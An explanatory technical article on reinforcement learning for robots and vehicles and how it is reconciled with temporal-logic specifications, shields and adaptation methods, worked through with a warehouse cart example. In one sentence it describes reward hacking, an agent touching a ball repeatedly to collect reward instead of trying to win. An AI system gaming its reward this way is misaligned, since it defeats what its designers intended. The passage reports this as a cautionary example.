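# Reinforcement learning in autonomous systems and its reconciliation with formal specifications

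## Learning from reward, and requirements about behaviour over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and shifts toward the actions that bring the most reward over time. Engineers use reinforcement learning for robots, vehicles and software whose surroundings are too complicated, or too little known, to program for by hand. Formal specification comes from the checking of hardware and software. An engineer writes down in logic which sequences of events a system may produce, using requirements such as "never enter this zone" or "respond after every request".

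A system that learns while it operates usually needs both a reward to learn from and requirements about its behaviour over time. But an agent can earn the highest possible reward and still break a requirement. A short calculation can show this once some terms are defined.

### Reinforcement learning

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. For a delivery cart in a warehouse, the state might be the cart's position and the colour of the signal ahead, and the actions might be the directions it can move in. The model assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and not on how the cart reached it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement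 learning and games, explains this property as having no memory.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has observed. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting favours finishing early. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the agent looks. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds, and a penalty three seconds away counts for about a fifth of its undiscounted value.

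To compare actions, many algorithms estimate a quantity written Q(s, a): the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, the standard textbook algorithm, keeps a table of these estimates and corrects one entry after every step. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The correction is

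Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- Q(s, a) is the old estimate, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces it.
- r is the reward the agent has just received.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the largest estimate in the table for any action a′ in the new state, so it stands for the best the agent currently expects from there on. The factor γ discounts it by one step.
- The whole bracket is the error: what the action now appears to be worth, minus what the table had for it.
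- η is the step size, between 0 and 1. It sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once.

Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, where only the lower exit gives a reward of 1. The table starts at zero, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. In the first episode the agent eventually steps down from the third cell into the lower exit, so the entry for that step becomes 1. In the second episode the entry for the step from the second cell to the third becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the entry for the step from the first cell to the second becomes 0.81. The effect of the reward therefore spreads back through the corridor one cell per episode. A penalty likewise enters the table only after some step has incurred it.

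An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward may never discover that another is better. It therefore has to divide its time between exploitation, using what it knows, and exploration, trying other actions to gather information. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise, regardless of how bad the alternatives look. In Murphy's example with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the inferior action 5% of the time whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration, which requires existing estimates, weights actions by their estimated reward. It takes the worse action 45% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

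Q-learning with a table of values provably converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair indefinitely and the step size shrinks suitably. The first condition is a problem for safety because those pairs include dangerous actions, such as driving into a wall. When there are too many states for a table, as with camera images, a neural network estimates the Q-values or chooses the action directly, and the proof for tables no longer applies.

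### Requirements about sequences of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for requirements that unfold over time. Its building blocks are propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the cart is on the crossing". A labelling function connects them to the system by stating, for each raw state, which propositions hold in it. Besides the ordinary "not", "and" and "or", the logic has four temporal operators, which Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) describe in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*:

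- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step ("always").
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true ("until").

LTL formulas speak about runs that never end. Here is a short one for the cart, which reaches its dock at step 4 and stays there for ever:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, then the same for ever |
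|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green (the signal is green) | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| crossing (the cart is on the crossing) | no | no | yes | no | no |
| dock (the cart is at the dock) | no | no | no | no | yes |

Unless otherwise stated, a formula applies from step 0. X green is true because the signal is green at step 1. F dock is true because the cart is at the dock at step 4. G green is false because the signal is not green at step 0. (not crossing) U green is true because the cart stays off the crossing until the signal is green.

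Longer formulas are built by nesting shorter ones, and are read from the inside out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds the formula G(r or X g) this way. The part in brackets holds at a step if r is true at that step or g is true at the next, and G requires this at every step of the run. If r and g both stand for "not crossing", the formula becomes a traffic rule that forbids the cart from spending two steps in a row on the crossing. The run in the table satisfies this rule because the cart is on the crossing at step 2 and off it at step 3.

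This traffic rule is a safety property. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. Their examples are the requirements that the level of a water tank never fall below one litre and that a valve stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

No finite recording, however, can prove a breach of F dock, because a cart that has driven for ten thousand steps without docking may still dock at the next one. Requirements that something good eventually happens are called liveness properties. Another example is G(request → F response), which means "after every request, respond". A finite recording can neither prove a breach of this requirement nor confirm that it holds, because a pending request may still be answered and a new one may always arrive.

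The difference matters in practice because every test ends, so a test can detect a safety violation but never a violation of pure liveness. Engineers often get around this by adding a deadline. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correctly classify "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property for a drone, since after 30 minutes it is clear whether the drone has met the requirement.

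Software checks a formula against a running system by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the propositions at each step and changes state accordingly. The automaton for the traffic rule needs three states: *off*, *on* and *violated*. It starts in *off* and moves to *on* when the cart enters the crossing. From *on* it returns to *off* if the cart has left by the next step, and otherwise moves to *violated*, which it never leaves. On the run in the table, the automaton passes through *off*, *off*, *on*, *off*, *off*, so the cart has kept the rule. If the cart had still been on the crossing at step 3, the automaton would have entered *violated* at that step.

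Alshiekh and colleagues call such a machine a safety automaton. It has a set of safe states, and a run satisfies the requirement exactly when the automaton never leaves them. For liveness, the automaton must reach certain states. The automaton for F dock has the states *waiting* and *done*, and a run satisfies the formula if it ever reaches *done*.

An automaton can also supply memory that the MDP's state lacks. The traffic rule needs no memory, since the cart's present position determines whether it has to move on. But whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open, and if the MDP's state records only that it is open, a policy that sees only that state lacks the information to apply the valve rule. The automaton for this rule counts the seconds since the valve opened, and pairing each state of the environment with a state of the automaton gives the policy that count. Könighofer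 and colleagues point out that, in the combined model, breaking a safety requirement means entering an unsafe state.

### When the best policy breaks the requirement

Now give the cart two routes to its dock. The short one runs through a corridor with forklift traffic, where the cart collides with probability 0.05, and a collision ends the run. The long one has no traffic. The cart always arrives, but the trip costs 2 more in time and battery. Arrival pays 10, and a collision brings a penalty of C. Leaving discounting aside, the expected returns are:

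Short route: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × C = 9.5 − 0.05C

Long route: 10 − 2 = 8

The two routes have equal average returns at C = 30, and for every smaller penalty the short route is optimal. A designer might think a penalty of 20 is severe, since it is twice the reward for arriving. But with that penalty the short route returns 8.5 on average and the long route 8, so an agent that learns perfectly will take the short route and collide on one trip in twenty. Its chance of completing twenty trips without a collision is about 36%. Under the requirement G(not collision), the long route ranks higher because it satisfies the requirement with probability 1, while the short route does so with probability 0.95 on each trip.

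The cart takes the short route because a collision penalty of 20 is too small to outweigh the route's benefit. This is neither a learning error nor reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer never intended. Murphy's example of reward hacking is a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

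Raising the collision penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. If the short route has collision probability p, it remains optimal for every penalty below 2/p − 10, which is 30 at a risk of 5%, 90 at 2% and 1,990 at 0.1%. A penalty of 50 therefore makes the agent refuse the 5% route but accept any route of this kind with a risk below 3.3%. To choose the right penalty, the designer also has to know p beforehand, and often the designer is training an agent because nobody knows such things.

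Very large penalties cause a different problem. If the long route is closed and the cart can earn 0 by staying parked, the best policy at any penalty above 190 is never to move.

Published reward functions for self-driving cars have the same form as the cart's. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, describes the simplest safety term as a negative reward for a collision, set by hand, and zero otherwise. A near miss therefore scores the same on this term as passing at a safe distance. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses −5 for a collision and +10 for arrival, plus smaller terms for progress and speed. Weighed against the collision and arrival terms alone, a detour that lowers the reward by 2 would raise the expected total only if it avoided a collision risk of more than 13%.

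*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows how far off reward values can be. It compares the scores that nine published reward functions give to a car that crashes halfway to its destination and to a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine give the crash the higher score.

They then calculated, for each function, the collision rate at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. Below that rate, the function favours driving. For the cart with a penalty of 20, the rate is one in three, since 10 × 2/3 − 20 × 1/3 = 0. Even the lowest of the nine rates was 2,000 times the estimated rate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions was for a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. The finding is about what the functions reward, not how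 often cars trained on them crash.

Knox and colleagues also address the obvious argument for mild penalties, which is that a heavy penalty may correctly teach an agent that still drives badly not to drive, so it never improves. They suggest starting with a policy that is already decent, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either approach could make a large penalty workable, but the reward would still trade collisions off against convenience.

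Even a perfect penalty does not prevent collisions while the agent is learning. If C is a million, the table still starts at zero, and the agent learns about the penalty by colliding. If the agent has already settled on the long route but continues to explore with ε = 0.1, it takes the short route on 5% of trips and collides on 5% of those. That is one collision in 400 trips on average, whatever the value of C. Alshiekh and colleagues make the general point that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only with knowledge from outside the learning process.

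### Three questions to keep apart

"Is it safe?" therefore runs together three questions, and a method can do well on one of them and fail another.

- Does the system meet the requirement while it is learning?
- Does the final policy meet it?
- Does the system still meet it after the environment changes?

With a penalty of 40, the long route is now optimal for the cart, so the final policy meets the requirement if training has converged and exploration has stopped. However, the cart still collided during learning. If the warehouse later sends forklifts down the long route and they hit the cart on one trip in ten, a fixed policy will keep using that route and the collisions will continue at that rate. Even if the cart keeps learning, it will learn about the forklifts by colliding with them.

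Könighofer and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups. Designers can reshape the reward, add a separate cost function with a limit on it (constrained reinforcement learning), or use a component called a shield to block unsafe actions as the system runs. Reward shaping and cost limits work through what the agent learns, so on their own they do not prevent unsafe actions in early trials. A shield can act from the first step because it uses a model of the environment, which provides the outside knowledge that safe exploration needs. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification during both learning and execution.

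That definition covers learning and the final policy. It covers a changed environment only as long as the model still fits, because, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, a shield's guarantee always holds relative to the model behind it. For example, a shield computed for a warehouse with no forklifts on the long route would not stop the cart from driving into one.

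## Choosing when the system adapts: before deployment or during it

Once forklifts appear on the cart's detour, its policy no longer fits its surroundings. Its designers could have prepared for that before deployment by training the cart under many traffic patterns. Alternatively, the cart could adjust while it works, through its memory of recent events, new weights for its neural network (the numbers that training sets), or a model of the warehouse that it plans with. These approaches differ in the data they need, how fast they adapt, how they fail, and what an engineer can check before the cart starts work.

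### Randomise in simulation, then freeze the policy

Engineers usually train robots in simulation, where trials are cheap and nothing breaks. But every simulator gets friction, motor delays and camera images slightly wrong, and a policy can come to depend on those errors. Roboticists call the mismatch the sim-to-real gap. Domain randomisation narrows its effect by training on many slightly different simulators:

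1. The engineer lists the quantities that the simulator may have wrong, such as mass, friction and delay, and sets a range for each.
2. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws a value for every quantity.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward the highest average return over all these draws.
4. The engineer freezes the weights and installs the policy on the robot.

Because step 3 uses an average, a policy can score well overall and still fail under a rare combination of conditions. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes variants that instead optimise the worst-scoring part of the range. These variants lose some performance but fail less often. The basic technique dates from 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on randomised synthetic images. In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended it to physical quantities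 such as mass and friction.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology flying with a frozen policy beat the other AI teams and three human world champions at a race in Abu Dhabi. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues describe the drone, which reached 100 km/h, in *MonoRace* (2026). Its policy was a network with three layers of 64 neurons that sent commands to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained it entirely in simulation and, for most of its controllers, varied nearly every physical parameter by 40 to 50%.

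The team's faster controllers were less reliable. The fastest finished two laps in 16.56 seconds. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, and most of the mishaps were due to hardware or development work. Simulation predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because the simulator left out errors in the drone's camera-based position estimate. The crash rate is the relevant measure for a requirement such as "never hit a gate".

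Engineers still choose the ranges largely by trial and error. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also about racing drones, varied thrust and drag by only 10% and mass by 5%, and added delays of up to 40 milliseconds. Its policies also worked on real drones without further training.

A range that is too narrow leaves out conditions the robot will meet, but *ZEST* (2026), a project on athletic robots, warns that too much variation makes policies overly conservative or aggressive. As an example of the conservative case, suppose the cart, moving at 2 metres per second, needs 1 metre to stop on a dry floor and 4 metres on a wet one. If its sensors do not show which floor it is on, a policy without memory must start braking 4 metres before every crossing to stop in time on both.

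Good results in simulation do not show that the training was varied enough. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for a four-legged robot, one trained with 128 randomised simulators and the other with 8,192. They scored about the same in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained with 128 simulators was less stable and earned much less reward.

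Freezing the policy before deployment has a clear advantage for formal guarantees, because the policy that the engineer checks is the policy that runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for such checks, which are discussed in the section on robots and vehicles. One check is enough as long as the real conditions stay within those it covered. A check that assumed friction between 0.4 and 1.2, for example, does not apply to an oily floor with friction of 0.25.

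### Infer the conditions from recent history

A single observation may not reveal that the floor is wet, but a few seconds of driving can, because the wheels turn faster than the cart moves. A policy that takes this history as input can brake early on wet floors only. One common way to train it uses information that only the simulator has:

1. In randomised simulation, a network called an encoder compresses the true conditions, such as friction and load, into a short list of numbers, z. The policy learns to act on the current observation and z together.
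2. A second network learns to estimate z from recent sensor readings and actions, which a real robot can also record.
3. On the robot, the second network keeps updating its estimate of z. The robot's behaviour changes with z while all the weights stay fixed.

Kumar and colleagues introduced this scheme in 2021 as Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA). It let a four-legged robot adapt within a fraction of a second, according to He and Xu.

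Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, applied the idea to drones with four rotors. They generated 1,000 simulated drones, trained a separate teacher policy for each, and then trained one student policy to imitate all the teachers. The student is a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Its input did not identify the drone it was flying, so it had to infer this from how the drone responded.

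The student has only 2,084 parameters. It flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and adapted within milliseconds. On one small drone, its average error on a fast figure-eight was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 for a policy trained specifically for that drone. A linear formula could also accurately recover a simulated drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the hidden state (R² = 0.95). This is good evidence that the policy infers the conditions rather than flying cautiously enough for any drone.

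Its failures came mostly from conditions that training had left out. Some real drones bobbed slowly up and down. The team suspects communication delays, because delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds reproduced the bobbing in simulation. A simulated drone with more than twice the highest thrust-to-weight ratio in training stayed under control but flew at the wrong height.

With a longer memory, a robot can adapt to larger changes. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 simulated robots, with a memory of up to 18 seconds that can continue past a fall. When a real four-legged robot had a knee locked, it learned to walk on its other three legs in 2 to 3 seconds. With its lower legs removed, it took 7 to 8 seconds to find a new gait. A two-legged robot without ankles fell in its first trial and walked stably in its third. These are demonstrations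 without success rates. The fall also shows a drawback of adapting from experience, since it would already have broken a requirement that the robot never fall.

*FADA* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, points out that such a policy can use what it observes only through a mapping from history to action that it learned in training. If training never rewarded a suitable response, the policy will not produce one, however much it observes.

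Engineers can still check a policy of this kind before deployment, but the check has to include the policy's memory, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. The automaton for the valve rule only had to count seconds, but RAPTOR's hidden state is 16 real numbers, so an engineer cannot go through its possible values one by one. The check should also let conditions change during a run, because after a sudden change the policy acts for a while on an outdated estimate.

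The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) also describes methods that write temporary weights during deployment and discard them afterwards. For formal checking, these belong with the methods in the next part, because the network that runs differs from the one the engineer examined.

### Keep updating the weights on the machine

If the robot keeps learning after deployment, it can in principle learn responses that its simulator never taught it. As and colleagues studied how to make this work in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. They used an actor-critic method, which trains two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return of an action, and the actor is the policy. Learning on the robot repeats four steps:

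1. The robot runs one episode with the current actor.
2. It adds the episode to a store of past experience.
3. The critic corrects its estimates on samples from the store, much as Q-learning corrects its table.
4. The actor shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly.

Continuing to train the actor and critic from simulation on the real robot can destroy a policy that already works reasonably well. The critic learned its estimates under the simulator's physics, so they are too high for some actions on the real robot. The actor shifts toward those actions and takes the robot into states where the critic is even less accurate, which leads to worse updates. As and colleagues call this the "downward spiral".

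Their analysis shows why the critic should learn faster than the actor. Suppose each critic update shrinks the critic's error e by a factor q below 1, and the actor waits for M critic updates before it changes. The distortion in the actor's update is then at most

β · c · qᴹ · e

where β is the actor's step size and c measures how strongly the critic's error affects the actor. With q = 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error, while 20 updates leave only 12%. The formula is an approximation that holds when the critic is already fairly close to correct, but the experiments agree with it. Updating the actor after every 20 critic updates, with a smaller step size, led to improvement on all three robots. Updating both together led to no improvement on any of them.

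Two further measures made learning more stable. Old data stayed in the store, where it made up half of each sample at first and was gradually phased out. The unchanged policy also ran for a few episodes before the first update, so that the critic had real data to start from. With the full method, the robot arm, which had often failed to grasp and lift a cube, learned in about ten minutes to succeed almost every time. People still had to reset the robots between episodes and keep them safe.

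A drone can update its policy much faster if the trial and error takes place in a simulator. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) start with a simple physical model and train a network during flight to predict the model's errors. The corrected model runs in a simulator that directly calculates how a small change in the policy would change the reward. On a real drone, two updates within 10 seconds of flight made up for a large error in the original model.

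They describe the result as a policy that continuously "overfits" to its current situation. This is useful while the situation lasts, but it also lets the policy drift. A cart that adapts to months of dry floors may lose its response to wet ones, and the loss will not appear in its average reward until the floor is wet again.

Every update produces a new policy, and a proof about the old policy does not apply to the new one. Even a small change in the weights can change the action in some state that the recent data did not include. Mallozzi (2018), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, argues that at least part of the analysis must therefore happen at runtime. A system that keeps learning needs protection at every step, such as a shield that checks each action regardless of which policy proposed it. The shield's guarantee can hold through any number of policy updates,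 as long as the shield's own model remains correct.

### Learn a model and plan with it

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Unlike Q-learning, which stores only how good an action is, a model also represents what happens next. If a floor becomes slippery, the agent can correct its predictions without relearning its goal.

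Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, built their method, SimDist, on this separation. They train a model in simulation that predicts future states, the reward at each step and the value of the final state. At each control step, the robot then does the following:

1. It samples many possible action sequences.
2. The model predicts the states and rewards that each sequence would lead to.
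3. The planner scores each sequence by its predicted return, r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀv, where v is the value of the final state and T is the number of steps the plan covers.
4. It averages the sequences, giving much more weight to those with high scores, and carries out the beginning of the result.
5. It plans again from the new state.

After each batch of real trials, the team updated only the part that predicts future states. They left the parts that evaluate those states unchanged, because a peg closer to its hole is better in the real world too. Their four-legged robot planned half a second ahead. On a Teflon-covered slope, the original model predicted that the robot's foot would hold, while the updated model correctly predicted that it would slip.

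With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as any competing method tested on two assembly tasks and two walking tasks. Standard fine-tuning often collapsed. Levy and colleagues did not test the recipe with delayed actor updates, so their results do not contradict those of As and colleagues. It remains open whether SimDist beats careful fine-tuning.

SimDist depends heavily on broad training data. In simulation tests, success at inserting the peg fell from 90% to 6% when the team used a tenth of the data, and to 10% when they used the full amount but only from an expert policy. A planner searches for high-scoring sequences, so it tends to find sequences that the model overrates, and data without mistakes gives the model little basis for predicting failure. Freezing the value estimates also limits how good the robot can become, because the planner cannot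 choose well between outcomes that those estimates do not distinguish.

A learned model can improve the planner's choices, but it cannot be used to prove that they are safe without a bound on its error. Suppose that, in every state and for every action, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε. The predicted probability of breaking a safety requirement within H steps is then off by at most H × ε. With ε = 0.001, that is 2.5 percentage points over a half-second plan of 25 steps. Over ten minutes at the same rate, the bound is far above 100%, so it is useless. The calculation also needs the worst-case error, whereas prediction tests like those of Levy and colleagues measure average error on recorded data.

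### Five methods on one robot

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared several of these arrangements on the same two-legged robot. They gave it a load of 15 kg, about 80% of its own weight, and separately put it on a slippery floor. Besides two ranges of domain randomisation and an RMA policy, they tested system identification, which estimates the real mass or friction from data and retrains the policy in a simulator with those values. Their own method trains a neural network to predict the robot's movements, corrects it with about 30 minutes of data from the new condition, and retrains the policy inside it. These are the success rates in simulation:

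| Method | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation (excludes both conditions) | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation (includes both conditions) | 0% | 0% |
| RMA, trained on the wide range | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model, then retraining | 97% | 99% |

Wide randomisation scored zeros because the robot walked on its knees. It stayed stable, but Dai and colleagues required upright walking and so counted this as failure. The reward function they list penalises a low body and ground contact by anything other than the feet, but the penalties seem to have been too small to enforce the requirement, as with the cart. System identification failed on the slippery floor because it estimated the friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25.

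On the real robot, the policy from narrow randomisation failed all five trials in each condition. After retraining in the learned model, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. The improvement is large but based on very few trials. The team did not report real-robot results for RMA or system identification.

The learned model could also be badly wrong. When its data came from a single policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy fell over immediately in the reference simulator. Data from a wide range of policies largely fixed this. Errors also built up over long predictions. In a separate test, training on simulated runs of 100 steps gave 94% success on the slippery floor, while training on runs of 1,000 steps gave 13%.

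With this method, the robot can adapt in batches. It works with a frozen policy while engineers collect data, correct the model and retrain offline. They can then check the new policy before the robot uses it for regular work. Collecting the data still carries risk, because the robot has to operate in new conditions with policies that are not yet suited to them. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as future work.

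Batches suit changes that develop over days or weeks, such as wear, new stock or a new warehouse layout. They are too slow for a robot whose knee locks in mid-stride. That robot needs to adapt within seconds, and engineers then have to check its memory in advance or protect it at every step.

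## Writing the requirement as a formula

Engineers need a requirement that software can evaluate, whether they check a policy in advance or protect it at every step. If the formula is wrong, a successful check only proves that the system meets the wrong requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this false assurance and identifies specification as the bottleneck.

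### Choosing a language

LTL is the usual starting point, and four other languages change what an engineer can express:

| Language | Example for the cart | What it offers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | G(request → F response) | Rules for runs that never end | No test can refute a liveness property |
| LTL on finite traces (LTLf) | F dock, before the trip ends | A verdict on every finished run | Cannot express "again and again, for ever" |
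| Signal temporal logic (STL) | Stay 0.5 m from people for 4 seconds | Measurements, deadlines and margins | Needs a threshold and scale for each quantity |
| Probability threshold | No collision on a trip, with probability at least 0.99 | A stated level of risk | Needs known probabilities or many trials |
| GR(1) | If the crossing keeps clearing, keep delivering | Explicit assumptions about the environment | Restricted form, and no promise once an assumption fails |

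LTLf has the same operators as LTL but treats the last step differently. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines X φ as true only if a next step exists and φ holds there, and F φ as true only if φ holds before the run ends. A trip that ends without docking therefore violates F dock.

Copying a formula from LTL to LTLf can change its meaning. In LTLf, the traffic rule G((not crossing) or X (not crossing)) fails if the recording stops while the cart is on the crossing, because there is no next step. Replacing "X (not crossing)" with "not (X crossing)" avoids this failure, although the two are equivalent in ordinary LTL.

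Requirements to repeat a task cause a bigger problem. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, written as G F office1 and G F office2. On a finite run, G F office1 is true exactly when the robot is in office 1 at the last step, so the combined formula would require the robot to finish in both offices at once.

STL works with measurements. Each proposition compares a quantity with a threshold, and each temporal operator has a time interval. If d is the distance to the nearest person in metres, G[0,4](d ≥ 0.5) means that d stays at or above 0.5 for the next 4 seconds. STL also gives each run a robustness score, written ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if it violates it:

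- For d ≥ c, the score is d − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest score in its interval, and F takes the largest. U combines these minima and maxima.

Suppose the cart measures distances of 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6 metres, one second apart. Subtracting 0.5 gives 1.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.1. The smallest of these is 0.2, so ρ = 0.2 and the cart kept the rule with 20 centimetres to spare. A single reading of 0.4 would have made ρ = −0.1.

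The score covers only the moments when the cart took a measurement. If the distance can change by up to 1 metre per second, it could have dropped to 0.3 metres between the readings of 0.7 and 0.9. If the engineer adds a speed limit with "and", the score becomes the smaller of a number in metres and a number in metres per second, so the engineer has to decide how many metres per second should count as much as one metre. The next section covers using robustness as a reward in training.

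A probability threshold applies to a policy rather than to a single run. It needs a stated period, such as one trip or one year, because even a 1% risk per trip adds up over many trips, as the cart's 5% risk did on the short route.

GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, pairs assumptions about the environment with guarantees by the system. Both sides can contain conditions on the start, rules for every step, and goals that recur for ever:

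(start conditions and step rules for the environment, and G F a₁, G F a₂, …) → (start conditions and step rules for the system, and G F g₁, G F g₂, …)

For the cart, G F clear → G F dock means that if the crossing clears infinitely often, the cart docks infinitely often. GR(1) can also express "after every request, respond" with one added bit of memory, *pending*, which a request switches on and a response switches off. The requirement then becomes G F (not pending).

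Engineers accept the restricted form because it makes controllers much easier to compute. For full LTL, computing a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. For GR(1), the time is polynomial in the number of states, although that number still grows exponentially with the number of propositions.

The arrow creates a loophole, because if the crossing never clears, the implication is true whatever the cart does. A controller could satisfy it by parking where it traps a forklift on the crossing. Engineers should therefore keep "never collide" outside the implication, so that it applies whether or not the crossing clears. The section on changing environments covers how to repair failed assumptions at run time.

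### Translating one rule

Take this rule for the cart: "Each time you pick up a parcel, deliver it before you pick up another." Roy and Huang use the same requirement for a service robot. The translation takes four steps:

1. Choose the propositions, here *pickup* and *deliver*. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, recommend that each proposition express one fact in positive form, with any "not" left to the formula.
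2. Translate the trigger. "Each time you pick up a parcel" becomes G(pickup → …).
3. Translate the duty. "Deliver it before you pick up another" becomes (not pickup) U deliver.
4. Decide when the duty starts. The cart is picking up a parcel at the current step, so the ban on pickups has to start at the next one. This calls for X.

The result is G(pickup → X((not pickup) U deliver)).

A plausible wrong translation is G(pickup → F deliver), which reads naturally as "every pickup leads to a delivery". Another mistake is to leave out X. These are the verdicts of the three formulas on four short runs, after which nothing more happens:

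| Run | Correct formula | With F deliver | Without X |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickup, then deliver | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| pickup, pickup, then deliver | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| pickup and deliver in the same step | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| deliver only | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The run with two pickups violates the correct formula but satisfies the version with F. After the pickup at step 0, the correct formula forbids another pickup until a delivery, but the cart picks up again at step 1. F deliver only requires some later delivery, so one delivery is enough for both pickups. Without X, even an ordinary run violates the formula, because "not pickup" would have to hold at the same step as the pickup.

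All three formulas accept a delivery with no pickup before it. The English rule does not cover that case, so the engineer has to ask whether it matters.

Software can find a run that separates two formulas. It translates both formulas into automata, feeds them the same events, and searches for the shortest run that only one of them accepts. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent. A separating run helps because an engineer who cannot choose between two formulas by reading them can usually say whether a particular run is acceptable.

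### How people misread LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods.

Writing formulas was the hardest task. The students got 47% of their translations from English to LTL wrong, and the researchers 28%. From LTL to English, the error rates were 23 to 24% for students and 15% for researchers. The researchers wrote only 58 formulas, so their 28% is approximate. The questions were about simple things such as coloured lights, and real requirements are usually harder.

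The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. For example, someone who wants "once the alarm sounds, the door stays locked forever" might write G(alarm → locked), which requires the door to be locked only while the alarm is sounding. The correct formula is G(alarm → G locked).

When reading formulas with U, half the students in one round and 9 of 11 in another forgot that φ U ψ requires ψ to happen eventually. Someone who makes this mistake would think that (not pickup) U deliver allows the cart to keep its parcel for ever.

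Another common mistake was the formula (G red) U (not red). It is true whenever the light is not red at the first step, because U is satisfied immediately if its right-hand side already holds. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly call it unsatisfiable, which shows that even specialists need to test their formulas on example runs.

### Using language models to translate

Language models now translate short robot commands well. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, counted a translation as correct only if software proved it equivalent to the reference formula. They also built a small translator that runs on a robot's own computer and trained it on data from each benchmark. The accuracies were:

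| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
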